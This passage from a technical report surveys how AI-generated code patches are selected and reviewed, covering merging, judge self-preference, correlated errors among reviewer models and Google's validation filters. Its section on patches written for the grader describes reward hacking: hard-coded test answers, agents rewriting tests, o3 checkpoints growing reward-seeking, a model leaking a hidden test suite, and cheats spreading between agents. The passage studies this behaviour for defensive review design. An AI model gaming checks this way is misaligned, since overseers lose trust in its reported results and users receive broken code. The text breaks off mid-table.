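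A judge can also read all the candidates in one request. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) found that its model could do this without special training. It argues that this has an advantage over voting because the model can assess each patch by its content rather than by how often it occurs. A later comparison on a stronger pool of patches found much less benefit.

### Merging candidates

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*. They applied different selection methods to the same pool of patches, which six leading systems had submitted for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

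| Method | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 388 |
| Best single system, known only afterwards | 396 |
| Vote on identical patches | 384 |
| The same vote, after regression tests | 392 |
| Patch whose wording is most similar to the others | 403 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro picks from the full list | 396 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a final patch | 317 |
| PatchFusion | 426 |
| At least one patch in the pool passes | 443 |

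Voting for the patch with the most exact duplicates did slightly worse than picking at random. With one patch from each of six different systems, exact matches are probably too rare for voting to be useful. Choosing the patch most similar to the others works better because it also counts partial agreement.

PatchFusion, the researchers' own method, makes more use of partial agreement among candidate patches. It groups patches that change the same files and use similar names, and picks a representative from the strongest group. It then splits the patches into small edits, keeps compatible edits that appear in at least two candidates, and can drop the rest. It does this without running tests or calling a language model.

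Merging can solve a task even when every candidate patch fails. In one example, Django's command for opening a database shell started the database program with no environment variables, so the user's settings were lost. A complete fix had to change two places in the code. All six systems failed, but three of their patches contained the right edit for one place and three contained the right edit for the other. PatchFusion combined the two edits, and the resulting patch passed the hidden tests.

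Cases like this are rare. PatchFusion resolved 421 tasks with the merging step switched off, so most of its advantage comes from better selection.

Letting a model write the final patch freely was much worse. In 96 of the 500 tasks, the patch from DeepSeek-V4-Pro was malformed or didn't fit the code. In 92 tasks, the pool contained a passing patch, but the model wrote a new one that failed.

A merged patch is also new code, so the reviewer has to run every check again rather than rely on test results for the patches it came from. PatchFusion doesn't use the tests to choose a patch, so their results are fairer evidence than a pass on tests already used for selection.

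These are the results on SWE-bench Verified for the three studies that report a full comparison:

| Study | One attempt | Selected patch | Any patch in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 16 attempts | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% |
| Jain and colleagues, 26 attempts | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Yang, Hu and colleagues, six systems | 79.2% (best system) | 85.2% | 88.6% |

Selection recovered between half and two-thirds of the possible gain in each case. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because the benchmark's tests accept some invalid patches. A task counts as solvable if any one of 26 patches passes, so a larger pool is more likely to include an invalid patch that passes weak tests.

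### Larger pools and more wrong patches

Researchers found this problem before language models wrote patches. SPR and Prophet are older repair tools that make edits from a fixed set of templates, such as adding a condition to an `if` statement, and submit the first patch that passes all the tests. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) let these tools edit more places in the program and use more kinds of edit. They studied 69 bugs in eight large programs. The table shows the results for Prophet, with a limit of 12 hours per bug.

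| | Standard set of edits | Largest set of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs for which a correct patch exists in the set | 19 | 24 |
| Correct patch found first | 15 | 6 |
| Incorrect patch passed the tests first | 4 | 11 |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 7 |

The larger set contained correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet fixed nine fewer. Some of the loss came from the time needed to test the extra candidates. The rest came from incorrect patches that passed the tests before Prophet reached the correct one.

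Better tests clearly raised the share of plausible patches that were correct. PHP had at least ten times as many tests as any other program in the study. With the standard set, Prophet found 285 plausible patches for the PHP bugs, of which 18 were correct. For the other programs, it found 2,564, of which 7 were correct.

Wu and colleagues caution that these ratios are specific to the older tools. Language models propose sensible patches far more often than a template search does. But they can produce an invalid patch that passes weak tests before they produce a valid one, and a system that stops at the first plausible patch will then submit the invalid patch.

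### Drawing until a patch is accepted

The effect of repeated attempts can be calculated. Suppose a system draws patches for one bug until a reviewer accepts one. As before, p is the share of patches that are valid, and r and f are the shares of valid and invalid patches that the reviewer accepts. The probability that it accepts any given draw is a = pr + (1 − p)f, so:

**probability of an accepted patch within k draws = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ**

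**probability that the accepted patch is valid = pr / a**

The first probability approaches 1 as k grows. The second is given by the same precision formula as before and doesn't depend on k. More draws therefore make the user more likely to get a patch, without making that patch more trustworthy.

Across several bugs, the accepted patches can even get worse. For example, 60% of the patches might be valid for an easy bug and 5% for a hard one, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.3.

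| | Easy bug | Hard bug | Both bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one draw is valid and accepted | 0.54 | 0.045 | 0.585 (sum) |
| Chance that one draw is accepted | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.99 (sum) |
| Accepted patches that are valid, one draw each | 82% | 14% | 59% |
| Accepted patches that are valid, drawing until both are accepted | 82% | 14% | 48% |

The percentages for each bug stay the same, but the share of accepted patches that comes from each bug changes. The hard bug supplies a third of the accepted patches on average after one draw each, and half if the system keeps drawing until each bug has an accepted patch.

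The user gets more valid fixes this way, 0.95 on average instead of 0.585, but the average number of invalid patches also rises, from 0.405 to 1.05. The extra draws are worthwhile only if an invalid patch does less than about 58% as much harm as a valid one does good.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) generated at least 200 programs for each short Python task in HumanEval and accepted those that passed the benchmark's original tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct.

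Weaker models had a higher share of incorrect programs among those accepted. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited draws, because GPT-4o's unfiltered programs were correct more often than their accepted ones. The share of incorrect programs also rose with the number of draws, because the easy tasks were solved early, leaving the hard ones.

The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each incorrect one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even if computing was free. If the penalty is high enough, it is best to draw none. Code Llama's error rate rose slowly enough that more draws made sense when the penalty was low.

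These tasks are much simpler than fixing a large project, and the models are old. Stroebl and colleagues also used tests written by people, which rejected no correct programs. Generated tests can reject correct programs. The researchers note that this could widen the gap between weak and strong models, but they did not test it. But the limit follows from the formula and applies to any model whose draws all come from the same distribution.

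It can be raised by changing the reviewer or the candidates. Here are the two bugs again, with the system drawing until it has an accepted patch for each:

| | Easy bug | Hard bug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 82% | 14% | 48% |
| Better reviewer, f = 0.03 | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Another author model, with 30% valid patches on the hard bug | 82% | 56% | 69% |

Using extra computing time to improve the review of patches can help more than using it to generate more patches. When Jain and colleagues increased the pool from 16 to 21 patches, the share of tasks their combined method resolved rose from 47.6% to 48.4%. When they instead kept 16 patches and ran the test-writing agent five more times, the share rose to 49.3%.

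Sampling more patches from the same model doesn't change the share that are valid, but another model may produce valid patches for the same bug more often. Some systems use this deliberately. For example, Zencoder, one of the entries in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), runs four agents on each task with different tools and a choice of two language models. In the pool that Yang, Hu and colleagues studied, the six systems together had passing patches for 47 more tasks than the best system alone.

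Varying the candidates doesn't remove the limit, because an additional model also produces invalid patches. If that model is no better on the hard bug, the user gains nothing. Stroebl and colleagues did not test varied candidates, and no one seems to have measured how much they help a system that stops at the first accepted patch.

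## Keeping the reviewer independent of the author

Many systems use the same model to write patches and to judge them. This is convenient because the model is already running and has read the code, but it can weaken the review. The model may favour a patch because it wrote it. It may misread the bug report the same way twice and overlook its own mistake. Its training may also have taught it to write whatever satisfies a grader, even if that doesn't fix the bug.

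Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, the patch for the web shop's quantity box returns 0 for `l0`, although the customer had asked for an error message. If the model accepts this patch only because the model wrote it, a different model would make a better reviewer. If it accepts the patch because the customer isn't charged, a different model may do the same, and the reviewer needs a clearer list of what the shop should do. If the author wrote the patch to pass a test it had seen, the reviewer needs one that was hidden from the author.

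### Do models favour their own code?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) describes models that scored their own texts higher than others' texts, even when people considered them equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. Removing the author's name from a patch may therefore not hide who wrote it.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, looked for this preference in code. Eight models wrote Java and Python functions from short descriptions. Each model then judged all the functions, including its own and some written by people. The researchers ran each function's tests to see whether it was correct, and calculated a *bias coefficient* for each pairing of judge and author:

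**bias coefficient = share of functions the judge accepts − share that pass the tests**

If a judge accepts 70 of 100 functions and only 40 pass, the coefficient is +0.30. A judge can have a coefficient of 0 and still be wrong about every function, if it accepts every bad one and rejects every good one and there are equally many of each.

These are the Java results for the five most reliable judges. The third column is the unweighted average of each judge's coefficients for the seven other models.

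| Judge | Its own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.41 | +0.26 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.72 |
| CodeLlama 34B | +0.37 | +0.45 | −0.27 |
| CodeLlama 13B | +0.26 | +0.34 | −0.42 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | +0.24 | +0.31 | −0.36 |

All five judges accepted too much model-written code, but only the two GPT models overrated their own code more than other models' code. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4-turbo, though Crupi and colleagues classify the effect size as negligible.

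The coefficient changes with the quality of the code even if the judge stays the same. In the notation of the precision formula, it equals (1 − p)f − p(1 − r). A judge that accepts 90% of valid patches and 30% of invalid ones scores +0.14 when 40% of the patches are valid and +0.26 when only 10% are. A high coefficient for one author may therefore mean only that this author wrote more faulty code.

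The human column is the extreme case because the researchers kept only tasks whose human-written function passes its tests. That makes p equal to 1, so the coefficient can't rise above zero and measures only how many correct functions the judge rejected. GPT-4-turbo does seem to have been harder on human code, since it rejected 47% of the human functions but only 28% of all the functions that passed. The reason may be the way people write code, or it may be task difficulty. People had solved every task, including the hard ones that the models mostly failed, and a judge is more likely to make mistakes on hard tasks.

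### When a preference is unfair

A model judging patches may be right to prefer its own. If it wrote `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page` for the page counter and the other candidate is `items // per_page + 1`, it should choose its own, because the other counts an extra page when `items` is a multiple of `per_page`. The preference is unfair only if the judge would have rated the same patch lower had another model written it.

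*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. It used tasks with checkable answers, including short Python programs, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On the programs and a set of factual questions, when the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer, it was correct 81% to 89% of the time, so most of their self-preference was justified. But a reviewer's main job is to catch bad patches, and when a large judge's own program was the wrong one, the judge still chose it in roughly 50% to 75% of cases.

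A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be showing favouritism, or it may simply not understand the task. A model that has just solved a problem incorrectly will probably find the same wrong answer convincing whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of being the better one. It gave other models' inferior answers a chance only 4.9 percentage points lower, so most of the apparent favouritism came from poor judgment. Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave other models', which leaves a substantial bias. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, only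 about half of the results remained statistically significant.

Newer models differ in whether they favor their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had each of 20 models choose between its own answer and one that two other models had scored as about equally good. Each model saw the pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted only choices that stayed the same. As a baseline, they measured how often the same model consistently chose a given answer when both came from other models.

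| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Better models weren't reliably fairer. Only 3 of the 100 tasks involved code, so these results are weak evidence of how the same models would judge patches.

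The researchers reduced the bias in four models by an average of 31.5% by having the judge compare the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity instead of scoring each answer separately. The answer that won on most of these criteria was chosen. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict is a simpler remedy, but the results conflict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced unfair self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this after applying their control, and in the 2026 study of 20 models, reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

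A team can test its own judge with the code prompts in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). The judge rates the same patch for correctness from 1 to 10 twice, once when the prompt presents it neutrally and once when the conversation makes it look like the judge's own earlier output. Since the code is identical, a consistent difference in the scores can only come from the apparent authorship.

### When two reviewers miss the same patches

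Having a different model review a patch removes the author model's favouritism towards its own work, but the second model may still make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two reviewers check 100 invalid patches and each misses 20. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses 20% of the 20 patches that got past the first, so 4 get past both, compared with 20 if they miss the same patches.

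Now suppose that 10 of the 100 patches fool every reviewer, and that each reviewer's other 10 misses fall at random among the remaining 90. Of the 20 patches the first reviewer misses, the second also misses the 10 that fool everyone and about a ninth of the other 10, for a total of about 11.

| Reviewers who must all accept | Invalid patches accepted, independent misses | Invalid patches accepted, 10 shared misses |
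|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 4 | 11 |
| Three | 0.8 | 10.1 |

Suppose 100 valid patches also came in and every reviewer accepted all of them. A second reviewer would raise precision from 83% to 96% if the reviewers' misses were independent, but only to 90% if they shared misses. In the shared case, a third reviewer would add almost nothing, since the number of accepted invalid patches can't fall below 10. Real reviewers also reject some valid patches, and each extra reviewer increases the number rejected.

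Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and take a vote on their outputs, in the hope that the programs won't all fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson took 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Writing the programs separately didn't prevent this, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

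### How similar are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

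Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, which makes it harder to get an independent reviewer by pairing two of the best models. Part of the agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest and would attract people too. The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. To estimate the rate of shared misses in patch review, we also need to know how often both are wrong at once.

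In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined how such similarity affects judging. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that tended to share their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

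Different language models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

None of this involves reviewing code. The closest experiment is by Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces of work, namely ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reviewed them in new sessions, without the conversation in which Opus had written them. These are the results of one set of reviews:

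| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 once | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 once | 64 |
| Opus 4.6 twice, in separate sessions | 64 |
| Opus 4.6 once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 |

The mixed pair found 21 more errors than the two Opus reviews, but Opus and GPT-5.4 still both missed 65 of the 150 errors. Opus missed 94 in total and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 94 × 86/150 = 54.

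It also isn't certain that the mixed pair did better because its models were different, since GPT-5.4 may just be the stronger reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. A second model also makes mistakes of its own. About 9% of the false alarms raised by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of these the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

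Song lists many limits. Software matched the findings to the planted errors by keywords and line numbers, only transcribed records of the Opus reviews remain, and the table shows one of the runs more favourable to the mixed pair. The experiment is still a better guide to patch review than exam questions are, because the reviewers had to find faults in work by a known author.

Some faults depend on knowledge that no reviewer has. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in five functions that follow specialist rules, and had four coding assistants each review every function five times without seeing the rules. Two of the assistants ran on Anthropic models, one on an OpenAI model and one on a Google model. One function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Google's Gemini caught this in all five reviews, while the other three assistants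 missed it every time. Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule. A second model family helped with that bug, but all 20 reviews missed a bug in another function, which broke a rule about which medical codes may serve as a main diagnosis.

Tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, but the person who wrote them knew where the bugs were, and five functions are far too few for a reliable rate. The medical example does show why adding models has a limit, since someone has to supply any rule that none of the models has learned.

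Models may also share reasons for rejecting good code. In Jin and Chen's study of overcorrection, the same four kinds of unfounded complaint were the most common for all five judges. The categories are broad, so two judges that make the same kind of complaint may still reject different functions.

### Patches written for the grader

The third problem doesn't require any misunderstanding. The web shop's only test for its page counter checks that 25 items give 3 pages, and this function passes it:

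```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    if items == 25:
        return 3
    return items // per_page
```

A patch that fixes only the case the test checks, and leaves the bug everywhere else, can't be the result of misreading the customer's complaint. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies in which coding agents wrote the expected answer into the program, rewrote the test files, or exploited the grading code.

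A likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader has a flaw, training can reward patches that exploit it. The model may also learn a general habit of working out what the grader will score highly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this habit *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Ordinary tests can't detect it, because a model aimed at pleasing the grader and one aimed at helping the user behave alike as long as the grader rewards helpful work. To separate these aims, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The more each copy's behaviour follows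 what it learned the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run with no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
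|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. It also increasingly followed the grader on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, when the grader's preferences in the documents conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

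One of these versions of o3 found a grading script in its working folder and added unrelated text processing to its program because the script checked for it. OpenAI never released these versions, and a finished model goes through further training that may reduce the habit or hide it. But Højmark and colleagues also collect examples from newer models. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite.

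A reviewer from another company doesn't solve this problem, because the author can write for any grader whose preferences it can predict. If the judge is known to favor long comments and error handling, an author trained this way may add them whether or not the patch works. Keeping the tests and grading scripts where the author can't read or change them helps more, as does running the final patch in a clean copy of the project. Someone should also read the patch, because the test won't catch a line like `if items == 25`, which is obvious to a reader.

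### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn a cheat from one another. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated.

In the team experiments, each agent could read its teammates' earlier code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a sentence to lone agents' instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

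In one experiment, cheating spread among agents even though a model read the submitted code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. The record contained a method that passed the test, which no honest solution could do. Warnings from other agents reduced cheating, but much less after the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labeled as accepted.

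Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of the models may depend on the task.

Every problem had a test that code could pass only by cheating, which created an unusually strong incentive to cheat, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The audits of SWE-bench showed that such tests do occur in practice. A team that runs several repair agents should therefore remove rejected patches from anything the next agent reads, and treat a report of a faulty test as a useful result rather than a failure to complete the task.

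### The case for letting a model review its own patch

Same-model review can still be useful, because the reviewer's skill matters at least as much as its origin. In the experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, models that were better at writing correct programs were also better at judging programs, with a correlation of 0.90. Song found that a small model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 20% to 24% of the planted errors per review, while Opus 4.6 caught 27% of the errors in its own work. On the ten Python modules, Opus had a slightly better overall score than GPT-5.4, although ten modules are too few to prove much. Replacing a strong reviewer with a weak one just to use a different model is probably a mistake.

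Reviewing in a new session also makes sense, because the original conversation contains all the model's arguments for its patch. In Song's data, Opus scored only slightly higher in a new session than in the original one, and the difference could be chance, but asking it to review again in the same session made the results worse. The cheating experiments provide clearer evidence. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

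Facts from outside the model can correct a misreading of the bug report that persists in a new session. Suppose the model still treats returning 0 as an acceptable fix for the quantity box. If it has to submit the order form with `l0` and check the page, it will find no error message. Similarly, if written criteria for the expected behaviour include "show an error", the model no longer has to decide what the customer meant.

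Google's study shows how useful written criteria can be to a judge, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge it tested, so it doesn't show how much worse a judge performs when it shares a model with the patch's author. To measure that, researchers would need to give the same patches and criteria to judges from several model families, including the author's own, and compare their errors.

### Which kinds of independence have the best evidence

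A review can be independent in one respect but not in another. For example, a test may be hidden but come from the same model as the patch. Wu and colleagues therefore advise against recording "independent validation" as a single yes or no. Their scheme has separate entries for who wrote each test, what the author could see, and where the expected results came from.

Here are four ways to make a review more independent, with the best-supported first:

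| Method | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code on tests the author hasn't seen | Many studies of real patches | The expected results may be wrong |
| Have people write or revise the criteria | One direct comparison, on 115 patches | The criteria drew on a known fix |
| Use another model | Mixed results, few of them on code | Models share many mistakes |
| Hide the patch from whoever writes the tests | Indirect | Nobody has measured the effect on accepted patches |

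Running the code comes first because researchers have repeatedly used it to find invalid patches that had passed earlier checks, as in the two large audits of benchmark patches. A test result also doesn't depend on whether the reviewer finds the code convincing.

The evidence for having people revise the criteria is narrower. In Google's study, their changes to the draft criteria mainly stopped the judge from rejecting valid patches, and the judge still accepted many invalid ones.

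Using another model as the reviewer ranks third because it is hard to tell whether the benefit comes from its being different or from its being more capable. Song's mixed pair of reviewers beat two reviews by the author's model but did not clearly beat two reviews by the stronger model. In the software-update study described earlier, test inputs from other models missed slightly more wrong repairs than a model's own inputs did. A second model is still worth trying if it is about as capable as the first, particularly for specialist rules like the one on fuel reserves.

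Hiding the patch from the model that writes the tests ranks last only because few researchers have tested it. The one small comparison, on GPT-4, did not measure how many wrong patches the resulting tests let through. But a model given only faulty code sometimes writes tests that pass only if the fault is present, and hiding the patch takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to wait for better evidence.

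Even a team with only one model can use three of these methods. Someone lists the expected behaviour, and a new session of the model writes tests from that list without seeing the patch. Another session then reads the patch together with the test results.

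## Deciding what to accept and measuring the errors

Each check gives a team some evidence for deciding whether to release a patch, discard it, ask a person to read it, or decline to attempt the bug. The team also needs to know how often those decisions are wrong.

### Which checks to run first

If a patch has to pass every check, the order of the checks affects only the cost, as long as no check uses another's results. Suppose check A costs a per patch and rejects a share u of patches, while check B costs b and rejects a share v. If the two reject patches independently, running A first costs a + (1 − u)b per patch on average, and running B first costs b + (1 − v)a. A should go first when:

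**a/u < b/v**

The check that takes the least time per rejected patch should run first. A checker for undefined names might take 1 second and reject 2% of patches, which is 50 seconds per rejection. A test suite that takes 120 seconds and rejects 40% uses 300 seconds per rejection. The name checker should therefore run first, although it rejects very few patches.

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) timed six tools that try to identify the invalid patches among plausible ones. The four that only examined the code or applied a trained model took about 1 to 10 seconds per patch, while the two that ran the program took 1 to 5.5 minutes. A model judge is also quick, but it should usually run after the tests so that it can read their results. A person's time costs the most, so people should review only the patches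 that remain after these checks.

### When one failure is enough

A failed check should end the review only if valid patches almost never fail it. Many of the checks in earlier sections don't meet that standard.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The patch doesn't apply or the program doesn't compile | Reject |
| The reported bug or attack still occurs | Reject |
| A regression test with a well-supported expected result fails on every run, and passed before the patch | Reject |
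| The program crashes in a new way | Find the cause before deciding |
| A generated test fails and nobody has confirmed its expected result | Check the expected result |
| The output changes for an input that the report doesn't cover | Ask a person |
| A model judge objects | Look for an input that shows the fault, then ask a person |
| A test times out or doesn't run | Run it again, and don't count it as a pass or a failure |

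A valid patch can still lead to a new crash. Wu and colleagues mention one that fixed its bug and, in doing so, triggered an unrelated defect already in the program.

Rejecting every patch that fails any check also discards many valid ones. If three checks each accept 90% of valid patches and err independently, only about 73% of valid patches pass all three.

### Google's two filters

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy from Google that combines several of these steps. The evaluation used 174 bugs reported by Google staff, each with a known fix and an accompanying test. A repair agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro made 20 attempts at each bug, and an attempt succeeded if its patch passed that held-out test. Only 11% of attempts succeeded, and all 20 attempts failed for 127 of the bugs.

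The first filter, *abstention*, runs before the agent starts. A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the bug report and a description of the agent's tools, but not the code, and predicts "success" or "failure". The agent attempts the bug only if the model gives "success" a probability of at least 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose on a separate set of bugs. The model's prompt lists five signs of a fixable bug: a clear problem, a precise location in the code, a small and local fix, a way to reproduce the fault, and a report that contains everything needed. The agent's success rate on bugs that passed the filter was 21% with this list in the prompt and 17% without it.

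The reports that passed averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for those that were declined, and mentioned more pieces of code. Some of the declined bugs may therefore be fixable with more detailed reports, though the study did not test this.

The second filter, *validation*, checks each patch in four steps:

1. Google's software builds the patched program and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. If the bug came with a reproduction test, the patch has to pass that test instead.
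2. The software discards the attempt if the last test command that the agent ran ended in failure.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a *fix specification*, which usually contains a diagnosis and a list of properties that a correct fix should have. It sees the report and the original version of the files that the patch changed, but neither the patch nor the known fix.
4. In a second call, the model reads the report, the patch, the agent's test results and the specification. It returns a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation.

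The software then calculates a confidence score. A "no" scores zero. For a "yes", the score depends on the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the n pieces of text in its response:

**confidence = exp((log p₁ + ... + log pₙ) / n)**

For three pieces with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is about 0.71. The researchers used the score only to rank patches, because it isn't the probability that a patch is valid. In the stricter settings, they kept roughly the top quarter or the top tenth of the patches that had passed the first checks.

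Patches that had passed the build and the tests had a success rate of 0.14. Validation without abstention raised this to 0.16 with the yes-or-no verdict, 0.21 for the top quarter and 0.29 for the top tenth. The verdict raised the rate only slightly because the model accepted 42% of the failed patches as well as 76% of the successful ones. It accepted 93% of the failed patches when it read the agent's whole record instead of a specification.

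Combining the filters worked better. The success rate in this table is the share of each bug's remaining attempts that succeeded, averaged over the remaining bugs.

| Setting | Bugs left | Bugs dropped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 174 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Abstention | 39 | 135 | 0.21 |
| Abstention and a "yes" verdict | 33 | 141 | 0.29 |
| Abstention and top quarter | 25 | 149 | 0.35 |
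| Abstention and top tenth | 12 | 162 | 0.53 |

Most of the dropped bugs were ones that the agent could not fix, but the percentages in the paper imply that abstention also dropped 30 of the 47 fixable bugs. (The percentages fit a total of 38 remaining bugs, one fewer than the paper gives.) Validation also filtered out good patches. When the agent had produced one successful patch for a bug, a developer would see it 54% of the time with the yes-or-no verdict, 36% with the top quarter and 16% with the top tenth.

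A specification can mislead the judge into accepting a wrong patch. In one example, the agent was asked to change how an app displays amounts of money in one particular case, but it changed a setting that affected every case. The judge accepted the patch because the generated specification identified the right function but did not limit the change to the reported case.

Cambronero and colleagues also tested validation on 198 null pointer bugs, in which a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. The bugs came from a live deployment. Abstention wasn't needed because each report showed where the program had crashed. The code's owners judged the patches, and the researchers judged any that no owner had reviewed. The share of acceptable patches was 0.38 overall, 0.46 in the top quarter and 0.62 in the top tenth.

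Validation helped less on 50 sanitizer bugs that came with reproduction tests. Of the patches that passed those tests, 50% were correct, and keeping only the top tenth raised this to 62%. But a developer who read four patches that passed the reproduction test would find a correct one for 74% of the bugs, a better result than any of the validated sets gave. With a good reproduction test, reading a few more patches may help more than adding another filter.

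Other companies have published little comparable work. Cambronero and colleagues mention a repair system at Meta that also uses a model to criticise patches. The figures Cambronero and colleagues report come from one company and an agent that failed on most bugs. Current agents would succeed more often, so filters like these would have fewer bad patches to remove.

### How strict to be

The strictest setting has the highest success rate, but it isn't always the most useful. The last two columns give the value of the good patches minus the effort of reviewing, measured in reviews, if a good patch is worth 5 reviews or 20. They assume that a developer reads one randomly chosen patch for each remaining bug and always judges it correctly.

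| Setting | Patches read | Good patches | Read per good patch | Net value at 5 | Net value at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
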